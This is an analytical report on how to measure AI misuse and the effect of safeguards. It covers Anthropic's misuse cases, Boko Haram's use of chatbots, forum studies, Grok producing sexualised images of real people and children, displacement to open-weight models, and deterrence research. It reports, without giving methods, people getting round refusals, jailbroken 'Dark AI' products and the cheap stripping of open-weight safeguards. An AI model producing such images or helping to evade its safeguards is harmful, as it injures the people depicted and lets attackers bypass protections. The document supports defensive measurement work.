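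Experts might do better if asked directly for the final figure. A commenter on *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a post about the project, suggested describing a new model's abilities to cybersecurity experts and asking them for the annual risk. Krys, who worked on the models, replied that narrow questions had worked better in the team's workshops, but said that whether anyone can reliably combine many small estimates into a total was a separate question. The laboratory trial provides a little evidence on how well narrow questions work. Its question was about as narrow and concrete as such questions get, and the median forecast for the AI group was still five times too high.

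Estimates of harm also vary widely where records are plentiful. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* compares 27 estimates of what cybercrime costs the world each year, which range from tens of billions to tens of trillions of dollars. Some of the highest may reflect the commercial interests of security companies. For rare disasters, there are no records to draw on. According to a GovAI report listed under GovAI's *Threat Modeling*, a catastrophic attack on the US power grid would be about 10,000 times as disruptive as any cyberattack on a grid so far.

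For common crimes, forecasters can learn within a year or two how far off they were. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel to forecast losses from cyber-enabled crime reported to the FBI. Those losses were nearly $21 billion in 2025. The median expert expected $25 billion in 2026 if AI progresses slowly and $31 billion if it progresses rapidly. For 2031, the two forecasts are $46 billion and $70 billion. The FBI's totals will show which forecast was closer, but they combine crimes committed with and without AI and can't include the crimes that a safeguard prevented.

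## What can records of actual misuse show?

AI developers have records that the police lack, because much of the misuse takes place on the developers' servers. They can see which requests their classifiers blocked, which conversations their monitoring flagged and which accounts they banned. In principle, these records could replace some of the guesswork about how many people attempt misuse and how long they persist. But developers can't see how many people never tried because they expected to fail, gave up on AI after a refusal, or misused it without being noticed, and a safeguard can change all three numbers.

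### Why counts mislead

The number of cases a developer detects is the number of attempts multiplied by the share it detects. Fifty detected cases could mean that it caught all of 50 attempts, half of 100 or a quarter of 200. If it detects only 30 the next year, misuse may have fallen, stayed the same or grown.

| | Attempts | Share detected | Cases detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 100 | 50% | 50 |
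| Second year, if some people were deterred | 60 | 50% | 30 |
| Second year, if people hid their misuse better | 100 | 30% | 30 |
| Second year, if misuse doubled and people hid it much better | 200 | 15% | 30 |

A stronger safeguard could lead to the outcome in any of the last three rows, because it gives people a reason to give up and a reason to hide.

The developer's decisions also change the share of misuse it detects. When Anthropic cut back on reviewing past conversations, it may have detected fewer cases even if misuse stayed the same. It has since added classifiers for high-yield explosives and weapons development, which could make misuse in those areas appear to grow.

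A developer could estimate the share of misuse attempts it detects by asking a red team to pose as misusers, without warning the staff who look for them. If the staff catch 20 of 40, the true detection rate is probably between 35% and 65%, so 50 detected cases would imply between about 77 and 142 attempts. This estimate of total attempts would be too low if real misusers hide better than the red team.

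Another method, which ecologists use to count animals, estimates the size of a group by comparing two independent ways of finding its members. Suppose classifiers find 40 misusers, and tips from other companies lead to 25, of whom the classifiers also found 20. The classifiers caught 80% of the people found through tips. If they catch the same share of all misusers, there are about 50 in total (40 ÷ 0.8). This is also an underestimate if the most careful people escape both methods.

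### What Anthropic has counted

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in areas ranging from cyberattacks and fraud to biology. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases and warns that they aren't typical, so nobody can calculate a rate of misuse from them. In a separate study of cyber misuse, Anthropic analysed 832 banned accounts associated with malicious activity between March 2025 and March 2026.

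The number of accounts can be higher or lower than the number of people. In the cases Anthropic describes, one Iranian operator used accounts in 16 organisations, while a single reseller's account served more than a dozen unrelated customers. Accounts also differ greatly in the harm they can lead to. One subscriber, probably a consultant to Mali's intelligence service, used Claude to build a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards. A count of banned accounts gives that person the same weight as someone who tried and failed to write a phishing email.

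Blocked requests are also hard to interpret. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from the Iranian operator, but the safeguards worked less consistently on the rest of the project, so the operator still used it to build surveillance malware. Ten refusals could also come from one person who kept trying or from ten people who each tried once and gave up.

A ban doesn't necessarily stop the harm either. The Malian system runs on local models, so closing the account did not switch it off. A group in Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for rockets had already built simulation tools that did not depend on Claude. Anthropic had blocked many of the group's requests, and one rocket test appears to have failed, but there is no way to tell whether the blocks contributed.

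Anthropic also tries to judge how much AI helped attackers by looking at the speed, scale and depth of their operations. In one breach, criminals went from a single stolen credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. That is fast, but the uplift is unknown because there is no control group. Skilled criminals might have needed anywhere from four hours to four weeks to do the same without AI.

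Only one of the published cases involved Claude Fable or Mythos, Anthropic's most capable and most heavily protected models, and it was an attempt to copy a model's abilities. This could be because the safeguards worked, but it could also be because fewer people had access to those models, the models had been available for less time, or their misusers were better at hiding.

### Five cases in biology

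Anthropic believes it is the first private company to publish evidence that people may have misused its products to develop biological weapons. All five of its cases involve working scientists, and the company does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm. The cases therefore can't be used to estimate the number of attempts in an uplift model, because that number includes only attempts by people trying to cause harm.

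The safeguards had different effects in the five cases. In one, a classifier blocked requests for help with a grant application to make a virus more transmissible. Anthropic investigated, then banned the accounts behind the requests in May 2026. The operator of the platform the scientists used regained access within days, and Claude later helped edit outputs from the same research.

In another case, a researcher spent weeks planning experiments on bird flu but could use only Anthropic's weakest models, because classifiers on the stronger ones block such work. The other three cases concerned animal venoms, toxins and the family of viruses that includes smallpox, and the work in them went ahead largely or entirely unhindered. Anthropic designed its classifiers to keep novices from making known weapons, and this research fell outside that aim.

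The first case provides a rare real-world figure for how long an account ban delays a user, which developers usually have to estimate. This operator returned within days. But the operator ran a service for dozens of researchers and had a strong reason to return, so a lone novice might take much longer or not come back at all.

The bird flu case comes closest to showing what a safeguard achieved. Anthropic estimates that the researcher received mostly clerical help, substantially less than a stronger model would have given. That estimate is based on what the company knows about its models, because nobody observed the same researcher working with a stronger one. Anthropic also knows only about the researchers it found, and those it missed may have received more help.

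Anthropic's most useful count may be the one from its search of 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states. It found about 35 distinct research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Because the search covered a fixed period and a defined group, Anthropic could repeat it every few months to see whether the number changes, which isn't possible with hand-picked cases. A fall would still be ambiguous, since researchers who disguise their institution would disappear from the count.

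### What former Boko Haram members reported

Interviews can reach people whose misuse no developer has counted. Antonia Juelich, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, held 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, a jihadist group in Nigeria. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, the former members described using ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek to plan attacks, repair weapons and improve explosives.

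The interviewees said the assistants sometimes refused requests, but trained members could deal with this. One told Juelich there was "nothing we haven't received an answer on", as quoted in Modern Ghana's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror*. These accounts show that the safeguards did not reliably stop an organised group.

They also suggest that the safeguards took effort to evade. Foreign jihadists trained selected commanders, and both of the group's main factions set up specialist units to use the assistants. Ordinary fighters generally had to pass their questions up to these units. So the group did the work of evasion in a few places and shared the answers widely. An uplift model that treats each attacker separately would count that work again for every fighter. Nobody recorded how many hours the units lost to refusals, or which questions they abandoned.

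Juelich does not measure uplift or claim that AI enabled attacks that would otherwise have been impossible. Former members credited AI with more powerful explosives and with teaching them to send 20 fighters where they had once sent 200. But HSToday also reports that knowledge of AI spread through the same networks that had long carried weapons skills and battlefield tactics, so some of the improvement may have come from the foreign trainers. The advice could also harm the group. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* reports that 18 fighters died while practising motorcycle jumps that the group had planned with AI, and eight made the jump.

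The interviewees described training sessions held between 2023 and 2025, and the last interviews were in mid-2025. They therefore encountered older safeguards, in an area where protection was weaker than it was for biological weapons. Anthropic added its classifiers for high-yield explosives later. The interviewees may also not be typical of the group's members, because they had all left it and had agreed to talk to a researcher who had worked on the subject for almost a decade.

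### What criminals discuss in forums

Online forums offer a much larger sample but less detail. Digital Watch's *Cybercrime communities face skills gap despite rise of AI tools* describes a study by researchers from the universities of Cambridge, Edinburgh and Strathclyde, who used a database of more than 100 million posts from underground and dark web forums. The news site CoinGeek reports that they examined 97,895 threads posted after ChatGPT's launch and read 3,203 of them closely. They classed 97.3% as not about using AI for crime, and another 1.9% as involving tools that write software from plain-language instructions.

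The researchers concluded that most offenders lacked the skills and resources to use AI effectively. If so, misuse might have been rare even without safeguards, and a developer would be wrong to credit its safeguards for the low numbers.

Refusals seem to get in criminals' way. Forum users discuss "Dark AI" products, which sellers typically advertise as jailbroken models, and there would be little demand for these if ordinary assistants answered everything. Yuri Neves and Emily Klein of Moonshot, an organisation that works against online threats, found something similar among extremists, the German broadcaster DW reports. Supporters on messaging channels worked together to get the answers they wanted from chatbots and shared the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions. Neither source gives the number of people who gave up. People have little reason to post about a plan they abandoned after two refusals,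 and good reason to keep quiet about one that succeeded.

The forum study's findings and Anthropic's conclusion that sophisticated cyberattacks no longer require sophisticated attackers could both be right, because Anthropic selected its most striking cases, while the forum researchers studied offenders in general. Most offenders could be getting little from AI while a few get a great deal, and those few may cause most of the harm. The forum threads also go back to late 2022, so many of them concern much weaker models.

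### Isolating the effect of a safeguard

None of these records shows what would have happened without the safeguard. A developer could find out by switching the safeguard on for randomly chosen users, but developers usually introduce safeguards for everyone at once, so analysts have to find another comparison.

The simplest method is to compare counts of misuse from before and after a safeguard is introduced. This requires counts over a long period, because misuse may already have been falling before the safeguard. Suppose a service receives 100, 90, 81 and 73 reports of abuse in the four weeks before a safeguard and 66 and 59 in the two weeks after it. The weekly average falls by 27%, but reports were dropping by about 10% a week throughout, so the safeguard may have had no effect. This problem is common because companies tend to act when abuse is at its peak and would probably decline anyway.

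A comparison with an unaffected service can account for such trends. If reports fall from 1,000 to 400 on the service with the safeguard, and by 20%, from 800 to 640, on a similar service without it, then reports on the first service would probably have fallen by 20% anyway, to 800. The safeguard therefore halved the number of reports.

This assumes that the two services would otherwise have followed the same trend and that the safeguard doesn't affect the second one. If the safeguard drove some people from the first service to the second, and they accounted for 100 of the second's 640 reports, reports there would otherwise have fallen by 32.5%, to 540. The expected figure for the first service is then 675, and the safeguard reduced its reports by only 41%.

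The third design introduces the safeguard in different places at different times, preferably in random order. If abuse falls in each country in the week the safeguard arrives there, a single news story or passing trend is unlikely to be the cause. A developer could do this with little extra work when a rollout takes several weeks anyway. If the harm is serious, however, it would be hard to justify leaving some people unprotected for longer just to improve the data. People can also disguise which country they are in, which would make the comparison less accurate.

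### Grok's image editing in January 2026

A recent case provides some of the data needed for these designs. In late December 2025, users of the social network X increasingly asked Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs. The abuse was frequent, and Grok posted the results publicly, so outsiders could count them.

Two counts of Grok's sexualised images differ considerably. Bloomberg's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reported that the researcher Genevieve Oh analysed the images Grok's account posted to X over 24 hours and found about 6,700 an hour that were sexually suggestive or "nudifying". Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reported an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, of 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000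 of children. That is about 11,400 an hour, 70% more than Oh's figure. Different dates, definitions and methods could account for the gap. If one count had covered a period before the restrictions and the other a period after, the gap could easily have looked like an effect of the safeguard.

The European nonprofit AI Forensics measured both before and after. Its *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that about half of 20,000 sampled images that Grok generated on X between 25 December and 1 January showed people, mostly women, in minimal clothing. By 13–14 January, the share was below 10%.

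These figures are shares, but the number of such images probably fell too. For the share to fall from 50% to 10% while the number stayed the same, the total number of images would have had to grow fivefold. That is unlikely, because Grok had meanwhile limited image generation to paying subscribers, as Nolan reported on 9 January in *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation* (2026). If the total had stayed the same, the number of revealing images would have fallen by at least 80%, and if the limit had halved the total, by at least 90%.

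It is less clear what caused the fall. X announced on 14 January that it had taken technical measures to stop Grok from editing images of real people in revealing clothing, but the share was already below 10% by 13–14 January. X may have introduced the measures before it announced them. The 12 days between the two samples also included the limit to subscribers, heavy press coverage and threats from regulators. The explanations lead to different predictions:

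| Explanation | Share of revealing images on X | Sexual images on Grok's own app and website |
|---|---|---|
| X blocked the edits | Falls sharply | Little change |
| Only subscribers could make images | Little change, unless subscribers ask for different things | Little change |
| Users lost interest or feared exposure | Falls | Fall too, if users there reacted in the same way |
| **What AI Forensics found** | **Fell from about half to under 10%** | **Still common** |

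The same researchers found that Grok could produce far more explicit images through its app and website than on X. They also analysed 2,000 user conversations on 19 January, and Euronews (2026) reports that an "overwhelming" majority depicted nudity or sexual activity. We would expect less of such material if people had simply lost interest.

A block on X is therefore the most likely explanation for most of the fall, but the evidence is not a full comparison with an unaffected service. A full comparison would require the share of sexual images on the app and website in December, measured in the same way. The app may also attract different users, and they can make images without posting them publicly. Fear of exposure could therefore have reduced abuse on X but not on the app, as a block would.

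X could have tested this better than any outsider. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reports that the company blocked altered images of real people in revealing clothing worldwide, but blocked newly generated ones only where they were illegal. X could have compared requests and completed images in countries with and without the second block. The comparison would be imperfect, since countries with such laws may also have had more press coverage and more active regulators. But a fall in completed images with no fall in requests would point to the block as the cause, while a fall in both would suggest that some people had stopped trying.

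### From common abuse to rare catastrophe

The Grok case is good evidence that a safeguard can quickly reduce a common form of abuse on the service where it operates. The same kind of evidence is probably less useful for biological attacks, for several reasons.

Grok produced 6,700 images an hour, or about 160,000 a day, which is enough data to reveal even a small change. In the worked example of an uplift model, by contrast, attackers succeed on average 0.72 times a year with a helpful-only model and 0.21 times with a safeguarded one. It would take just over four years without a successful attack to reject the higher rate at the usual 5% level. Even if the safeguard worked exactly as the example assumes, there would be only a 42% chance of no successful attack in that time, and the developer would have replaced the model many times by then.

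The number of requests needed to cause harm also differs. A user on X could cause harm with a single request, so blocking that request prevented the harm, at least on that service. A weapons project needs many answers, so blocking 90% of the requests might end the project or only delay it.

The people involved also differ. Many people who used Grok to undress someone in a photo had probably made little effort and would not have made much more. Boko Haram's specialist units had training, outside help and a reason to persist, and they found refusals manageable. Their use of AI was still conventional, though some former members told Juelich the group had once considered mass-casualty weapons. Graig Klein, a terrorism researcher at Leiden University quoted by Modern Ghana, thinks AI is more likely to make such groups better at what they already do than to lead to new kinds of attack. If a group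 did attempt something new, a count of images on X couldn't show how long its members would keep trying.

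## Do people who are blocked go elsewhere?

A safeguard can work very well on one developer's model but prevent much less misuse overall, because the people it blocks may find help elsewhere. When X stopped Grok from undressing people in photographs, sexual images were still common on Grok's own app and website. People refused by one assistant can give up, wait for a jailbreak or a better model, try a rival assistant, or use an open-weight model. Criminologists call a move to another tool, method or target "displacement", and have long studied it in ordinary crime.

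### Eighty people stopped, 45 fewer users

Suppose 100 people would use an assistant to cause some harm, and its safeguard stops 80 of them. Thirty of the 80 give up, and the other 50 move to a tool that gives 70% as much help. Together those 50 get as much help as 35 users of the original assistant (50 × 0.7), so the net reduction is equivalent to 45 users (80 − 35), not 80. In general:

net reduction = people stopped − (people who move × relative help from the substitute)

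The next table varies both unknowns. In every case, the developer's own records would show the same fall of 80 users.

| Of the 80 people stopped | Substitute gives 30% as much help | 70% as much | 95% as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 move | 74 | 66 | 61 |
| 50 move | 65 | 45 | 32.5 |
| All 80 move | 56 | 24 | 4 |

In the formula, harm is proportional to help, which is only roughly true. If a project fails whenever one essential piece is missing, a tool that gives 70% as much help may produce far less than 70% as much harm. But if the missing 30% is in a textbook, the attacker may lose almost nothing by switching to that tool.

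The substitute may also have safeguards. If they stop half of the 50 newcomers, the rest count as 17.5 users and the net reduction rises from 45 to 62.5. One developer's safeguard therefore prevents more harm when its rivals have good safeguards too.

No study appears to have measured how many blocked misusers go elsewhere. Boko Haram's specialist units used several assistants, but nobody recorded whether refusals made them switch. One well-documented case of displacement involves a defender, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download. After OpenAI's agents broke into its servers, Hugging Face tried to investigate with leading closed models, which run only on their developers' servers. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that the models' safeguards blocked the work as a suspected attack, so Hugging Face used open-weight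 models instead. One case can't establish how often blocked users switch, and Hugging Face has far more expertise than most misusers.

The developer also loses information when blocked users go elsewhere. Anthropic could find the scientists in its five biology cases because they used its servers. If a safeguard drives someone to an open-weight model on their own hardware, no company can review the conversations, close the account or alert the police. People who move may therefore become harder to stop.

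### Which tools would answer?

A blocked person needs only one capable model that will answer, so the strictness of the most permissive capable model matters more than the average. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* found that the share of dangerous biology questions models refused ranged from under 10% to almost all. The best open-weight model refused fewer than half. But many of the models that seldom refused were older or smaller, so some people who switched would get worse help.

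Open-weight models did better in a test by Tech Against Terrorism, a British nonprofit that put hundreds of requests to more than 130 models. They scored about the same as closed models, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*. The requests concerned terrorist plots, whereas SecureBio's concerned biology, where some developers of closed models have invested most in protection. But open-weight models with their safeguards removed failed every time. One small Meta model's score fell from 97 out of 100 to about 3.

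Such models are easy to find. Hugging Face hosted more than 29,000 repositories that advertised models as uncensored or without safeguards, but Tech Against Terrorism found no evidence that terrorists or extremists used them, apart from one extremist chatbot. They may have had little need to, since former Boko Haram members described getting answers from ordinary assistants. The test measured whether a model supplied what the researchers asked for, not whether anyone could act on it, and a small model from 2024 may answer every question without being much use.

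### How good are open-weight substitutes?

RAND tested several of the more capable open-weight models for biosecurity risks. Steph Guerra, who led the study, said in a RAND interview that their capabilities were "quite comparable" to those of frontier models, and that removing their safeguards was trivial and cheap. She thinks many capable actors could remove them. She stresses that nobody can easily test how much a model adds to the whole process of an attack.

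*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) estimates that removing an open-weight model's safeguards may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, even if the model resists removal fairly well, while FAR.AI put the cost of a universal jailbreak for the best-protected closed models above $14,200. An attacker also pays to remove the safeguards only once, because the developer can't patch that copy of the model or ban the attacker from using it.

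An uplift model that ignores the substitutes available to blocked users overstates what a safeguard prevents. In the worked example, expected successes were 0.08 a year with no assistant, 0.72 with a helpful-only model and 0.21 with the safeguarded one. Suppose an open-weight model without safeguards gives 70% of the helpful-only model's uplift. Attackers who use it would have 0.53 expected successes a year (0.08 + 0.7 × 0.64), so they would prefer it to the safeguarded assistant. The developer's safeguards would then prevent 0.19 successes a year (0.72 − 0.53) instead of 0.51, and strengthening them would not prevent any more.

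That calculation assumes that every attacker knows about the open-weight model and can run it. If only half can, the safeguards prevent about 0.35 successes a year. The skill and hardware needed to run a large model therefore affect how much a closed model's safeguards reduce misuse.

### How far behind are they?

Estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones range from a few months to less than a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the gap at less than a year on prominent benchmarks, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts it at only several months. SecureBio estimates about four months. For cyber capabilities, AISI found in August 2026 that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind (Semafor, *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds*, 2026).

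The gap between open-weight and closed models can be very small on a single test. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's leading closed model on a test of practical biology in August 2025. Two Chinese open-weight models performed comparably. But a gap in points can't be converted directly into months of lag, because scores also bunch together when a test no longer separates good models.

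### What is a delay worth?

If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind closed ones, a closed model's safeguard will delay some misuse rather than prevent it. Attackers who can't get a capability from the closed model today will probably be able to get it from an open-weight model within that time.

The value of the delay depends on what defenders do with it. Suppose a closed model gains a dangerous capability today, and a defence that makes the capability harmless will be ready later. Without safeguards, society is exposed from today until the defence is ready. Perfect safeguards on closed models would postpone the start of that exposure until an open-weight model catches up.

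| Defence ready after | Exposure without safeguards | Exposure with a lag of 4 / 7 months | Share of exposure prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6 months | 2 / 0 months | 67% / 100% |
| 12 months | 12 months | 8 / 5 months | 33% / 58% |
| 5 years | 60 months | 56 / 53 months | 7% / 12% |

A lag of months therefore helps most against threats that defenders can deal with quickly, such as a software flaw that a company can repair. It helps much less where the defence is a new screening system or vaccine programme that takes years. It also helps less if the safeguards slow the defenders, as they did at Hugging Face.

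Even if defences never improve, the delay prevents the attacks that would have happened during it, and it recurs with each new model. Suppose each year of progress in unsafeguarded frontier models would add 0.3 successful attacks a year. Keeping attackers four to seven months behind would then prevent 0.10 to 0.18 successful attacks a year.

Some people will also lose interest while they wait. Righetti's rule of thumb is that about a quarter of those who work on a plan for one month are still working on it after four months, and about a seventh after seven months. Waiting takes less effort than working, so the share who are still interested when the delay ends could be considerably higher.

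### Is a developer responsible only for what it adds?

People disagree about whether a developer should take credit, or blame, for what attackers could get elsewhere. On one view, only the marginal risk counts. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* calls this risk minimal for an open-weight model that merely reproduces cheap and accessible tools. On this view, withholding such a model would deprive legitimate users of its benefits without making anyone much safer. In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, urged policymakers not to prohibit open-weight models. In their letter, which Anthropic did not sign, they acknowledged "real and distinct risks" but argued that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use.

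Critics reply that the baseline rises with every release, which one of the trial researchers described as the "boiling frog" problem. The problem can arise even without successive releases. Suppose two developers offer equally capable models without safeguards, and either model alone would raise attackers' success rate from 5% to 15%. Each developer can truthfully say its model adds nothing, because attackers would otherwise use the other one. Together the models add ten percentage points, but neither developer's assessment includes that increase.

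The same arithmetic gives developers less reason to add safeguards. If one of the two developers introduces a perfect safeguard and all the attackers move to the other model, the success rate stays at 15%. It falls to 5% only when the second developer does the same. The first safeguard is necessary for that fall, but a test of it alone would have found no effect.

Marginal risk is the right measure for predicting what one release will change. Measuring how much risk the whole industry is creating requires a fixed baseline instead. Anthropic, for example, used the tools of 2023 as the baseline for its 2025 safeguards. A developer could report both figures.

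Anyone who uses a marginal baseline also has to decide whether a capability behind a safeguard counts as available. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* would scrutinize open-weight models most intensively when they exceed the closed frontier and less when they are well below it. But if the safeguards on the frontier models hold, an open-weight model well below the frontier could still be the most helpful tool an attacker can get, so the baseline should be what attackers can actually use.

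The version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework published in April 2025 lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. That last condition considers only the risk the adjustment would add, so it is easier to meet once a rival's system has already raised the overall risk.

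OpenAI also compared its open-weight model with others before releasing it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tested a version of gpt-oss that they had made as capable as they could in biology and cybersecurity. It performed worse than OpenAI's closed o3, which was below the level the company classes as "High" in both fields, so it met both an absolute and a relative standard. The choice of baseline matters more when a model exceeds such a level but is no more capable than its rivals.

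Other developers provide much less evidence. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the Chinese company Z.ai published no safety framework for its open-weight GLM-5.2. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one met all four of its proposed evaluation standards, and most met none. A developer that claims its model adds little to existing tools may therefore be comparing it with models whose risks nobody has properly tested.

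### Defences that work whichever tool people use

*Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* (RAND, August 2026) proposes nine measures against a large-scale biological attack, most of which lie outside the model. Three restrict access to dangerous information and AI tools, and include safeguards for open-weight models. One expands screening of customers and orders for materials that could go into a weapon. Two detect misuse by monitoring how people use AI and by sharing warnings between companies and governments. The last three aim to deter attacks through early warning, rapid response to outbreaks and the ability to identify the attacker.

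A measure such as screening applies whichever assistant the attacker used, so attackers can't avoid it by switching to another one. In the example with 100 users, the equivalent of 55 remain after displacement (the 20 whom the safeguard never stopped, plus 35). If screening stops 40% of them, 33 remain. If the developer instead improves its safeguard to stop 90 people rather than 80, and the same proportion move, the number remaining falls only from 55 to about 49. Screening would achieve as much by stopping one in ten of the 55.

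The effects of the two measures can't be added together. The safeguard alone stops 45 users and screening alone stops 40, but together they stop 67 rather than 85, because both would stop some of the same people. An estimate of what a safeguard prevents should therefore come with a list of the other defences in place.

Even 67 is optimistic if the people who get past the safeguard are unusually capable, since they are also more likely to get past the screening. RAND expects limits on materials and information to work best against lone individuals with few resources. Well-funded groups and states can often get round these limits, so against them RAND relies more on raising the costs of an attack and the chance of being caught. Guerra thinks a model's safeguards might stop a lone actor but would not by themselves slow a sophisticated state programme.

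If AI companies and suppliers shared warnings, they could detect some of the people who go elsewhere after being blocked. Someone who tries several assistants and orders from several suppliers leaves a signal with each, but each signal may look harmless alone. Homeland Security News Wire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, which summarises the report, says that such signals can form a recognisable pattern when analysts see them together, which no single company can do. Running a model on a private computer leaves no such signal, although ordering materials would still leave one with the supplier.

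These measures have drawbacks and can send blocked people elsewhere. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) notes that restricting public biological data could slow research. Guerra would address this by giving legitimate scientists tiered access. RAND also warns that several measures lose their effectiveness if the United States acts alone. For example, a buyer turned away by an American supplier might order from a country that does not screen.

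## How has deterrence been measured in other fields?

No study has measured how many people give up on misusing AI because of a safeguard, but researchers have measured deterrence for several other online offences. Those offences were frequent and left a trace, and researchers could usually compare the results with a group, country or period without the countermeasure.

### A decoy website

The cleanest evidence comes from an experiment on warning messages. In *Effects of automated messages on internet users* (2021), Prichard, Wortley and colleagues set up a fake website that claimed to offer "barely legal" pornography. They randomly assigned 419 would-be visitors to five groups. One group went straight to the landing page. Each of the other four first saw a different warning: that such material may harm viewers, that it may harm victims, that police can trace internet addresses, or that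 it may be illegal. The researchers then recorded who tried to enter.

Without a warning, 27% turned back, compared with 38% to 52% of those who saw one, depending on the message. The warning about illegality worked best. It roughly tripled the odds of turning back, which means it cut the share who went on from 73% to about 48%. With the weakest warning, the share who turned back was 11 percentage points higher than with no warning, a difference that could be due to chance in groups of this size.

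Unlike volunteers in an uplift trial, these visitors came to the site on their own and presumably did not know they were being studied. The main weakness is that the experiment recorded one decision on one site, so it could not show whether someone who turned back then opened a different site.

CrimeSolutions, a US Department of Justice site that reviews crime prevention programmes, rates the warnings as effective but notes that the decoy used "barely legal" pornography as a proxy for illegal images of children. People who seek out illegal material may be harder to deter. *Pathways and Prevention for Indecent Images of Children Offending* reports interviews with people who had committed such offences. Most had never seen an online warning, and those who had seen one carried on. But interviews with offenders leave out anyone whom a warning stopped, so they can't show how often warnings work.

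Later experiments found similar effects. *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images* (Prichard, Scanlan and Krone, 2022) used a fake site that offered free pornography to men who uploaded a sexual image of a woman. The experiment included 528 men. Of those shown no warning, 60% tried to enter the site, compared with 43% of those shown a text warning and 38% of those shown the same text with an animation.

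Prichard, Wortley and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of therapeutic and deterrent messages on Internet users*, report that three quarters of the control group tried to enter a "barely legal" site, compared with 35% to 47% of people who saw a warning. This may not independently confirm the first experiment, because the researchers may have reused its control group. The control group again had exactly 100 people, and the published odds ratios imply that 27% of them turned back, the same share as before. If the group was reused and unusually few people in it turned back, both studies would exaggerate the effect.

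### A warning on a real website

Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues (2024), in *reThink Chatbot Evaluation*, studied a warning that Pornhub began showing in February 2021 to UK users whose searches suggested an interest in child sexual abuse material. In March 2022 the site added a chatbot that referred these users to an anonymous counselling service.

The share of searches that triggered the warning fell by 20%, from an average of 0.101% in July 2021, when there was no chatbot, to 0.080% in July 2022, when there was one. It then rose by 9% to 0.088% in July 2023, when the chatbot was switched off for about four weeks. Switching a measure off gives better evidence than a single before-and-after comparison, because a steady downward trend would not reverse at that moment. But the site had also changed the wording of the warning in May and June 2023, which may have contributed to the rise.

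The main weakness is that the data begin in July 2021, five months after the warning appeared, so nobody can tell from them how many searches the warning itself prevented. Scanlan and colleagues also counted browser sessions rather than people, and could not see whether users went to other sites.

They describe the 82% of warned sessions with only one warning as showing "desist" behaviour. But a single warning means only that the user made no further search in that session that triggered one. Some of these users would have searched only once anyway, and without an unwarned group nobody knows how many. In about 5,600 of the 2.2 million warned sessions, labelled the "persist" group, users kept searching despite the warnings.

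The chatbot appeared about 2.8 million times but led to only 1,656 requests for information, 490 visits to the counselling website and 68 identified calls or chats. Some callers were terrified that the police were coming, while others only wanted staff to remove the warning. Judged by calls alone, the chatbot would have seemed to have almost no effect, but it may have reduced searches by more than a tenth.

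A randomised trial on a live platform could avoid several of these problems. *Reducing sexual predation and victimization through warnings and awareness among high-risk users* reports such a trial on an online communication platform. Warnings reduced risky behaviour among women for up to 12 weeks but had no effect on men. The trial mostly concerned people at risk of becoming victims, so it provides little evidence about offenders. It does show that researchers can follow the effect of a warning for months.

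### Police action against attacks for hire

"Booters" are websites that sell denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a victim's website or internet connection with traffic. A month's subscription typically costs $10 to $20, and many customers are young video game players. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) measured how police action affected the number of attacks. The study used records from decoy computers that detect one common type of attack, and checked them against the attack totals that booters publish.

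Police can't seize websites at random, so Collier and colleagues used an interrupted time series. This method estimates the trend and seasonal pattern in a series of counts, then tests whether the counts depart from that pattern after an intervention. In simplified form, their model is:

log(expected attacks per week) = constant + 0.010 × week + seasonal terms + c

The last term, c, applies only while an intervention is having an effect. The 0.010 means attacks were otherwise growing by about 1% a week. After the FBI seized 15 booter domains in December 2018, c was −0.393, so attacks were at e^−0.393, or 67.5%, of the expected level, a fall of 32%.

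The method needs a long and fairly regular record before the intervention, and it assumes that nothing else changed the number of attacks at the same time. The next table lists the five drops that Collier and colleagues found between June 2016 and April 2019. The last column is the size of each drop multiplied by its length, which gives the number of normal weeks' worth of attacks that did not happen.

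| Event before the drop | Fall in attacks | Duration | Weeks' worth of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hacking forum closes its booter section, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks | 3.9 |
| Sentencing linked to the booter vDOS, December 2017 | 24% | 3 weeks | 0.7 |
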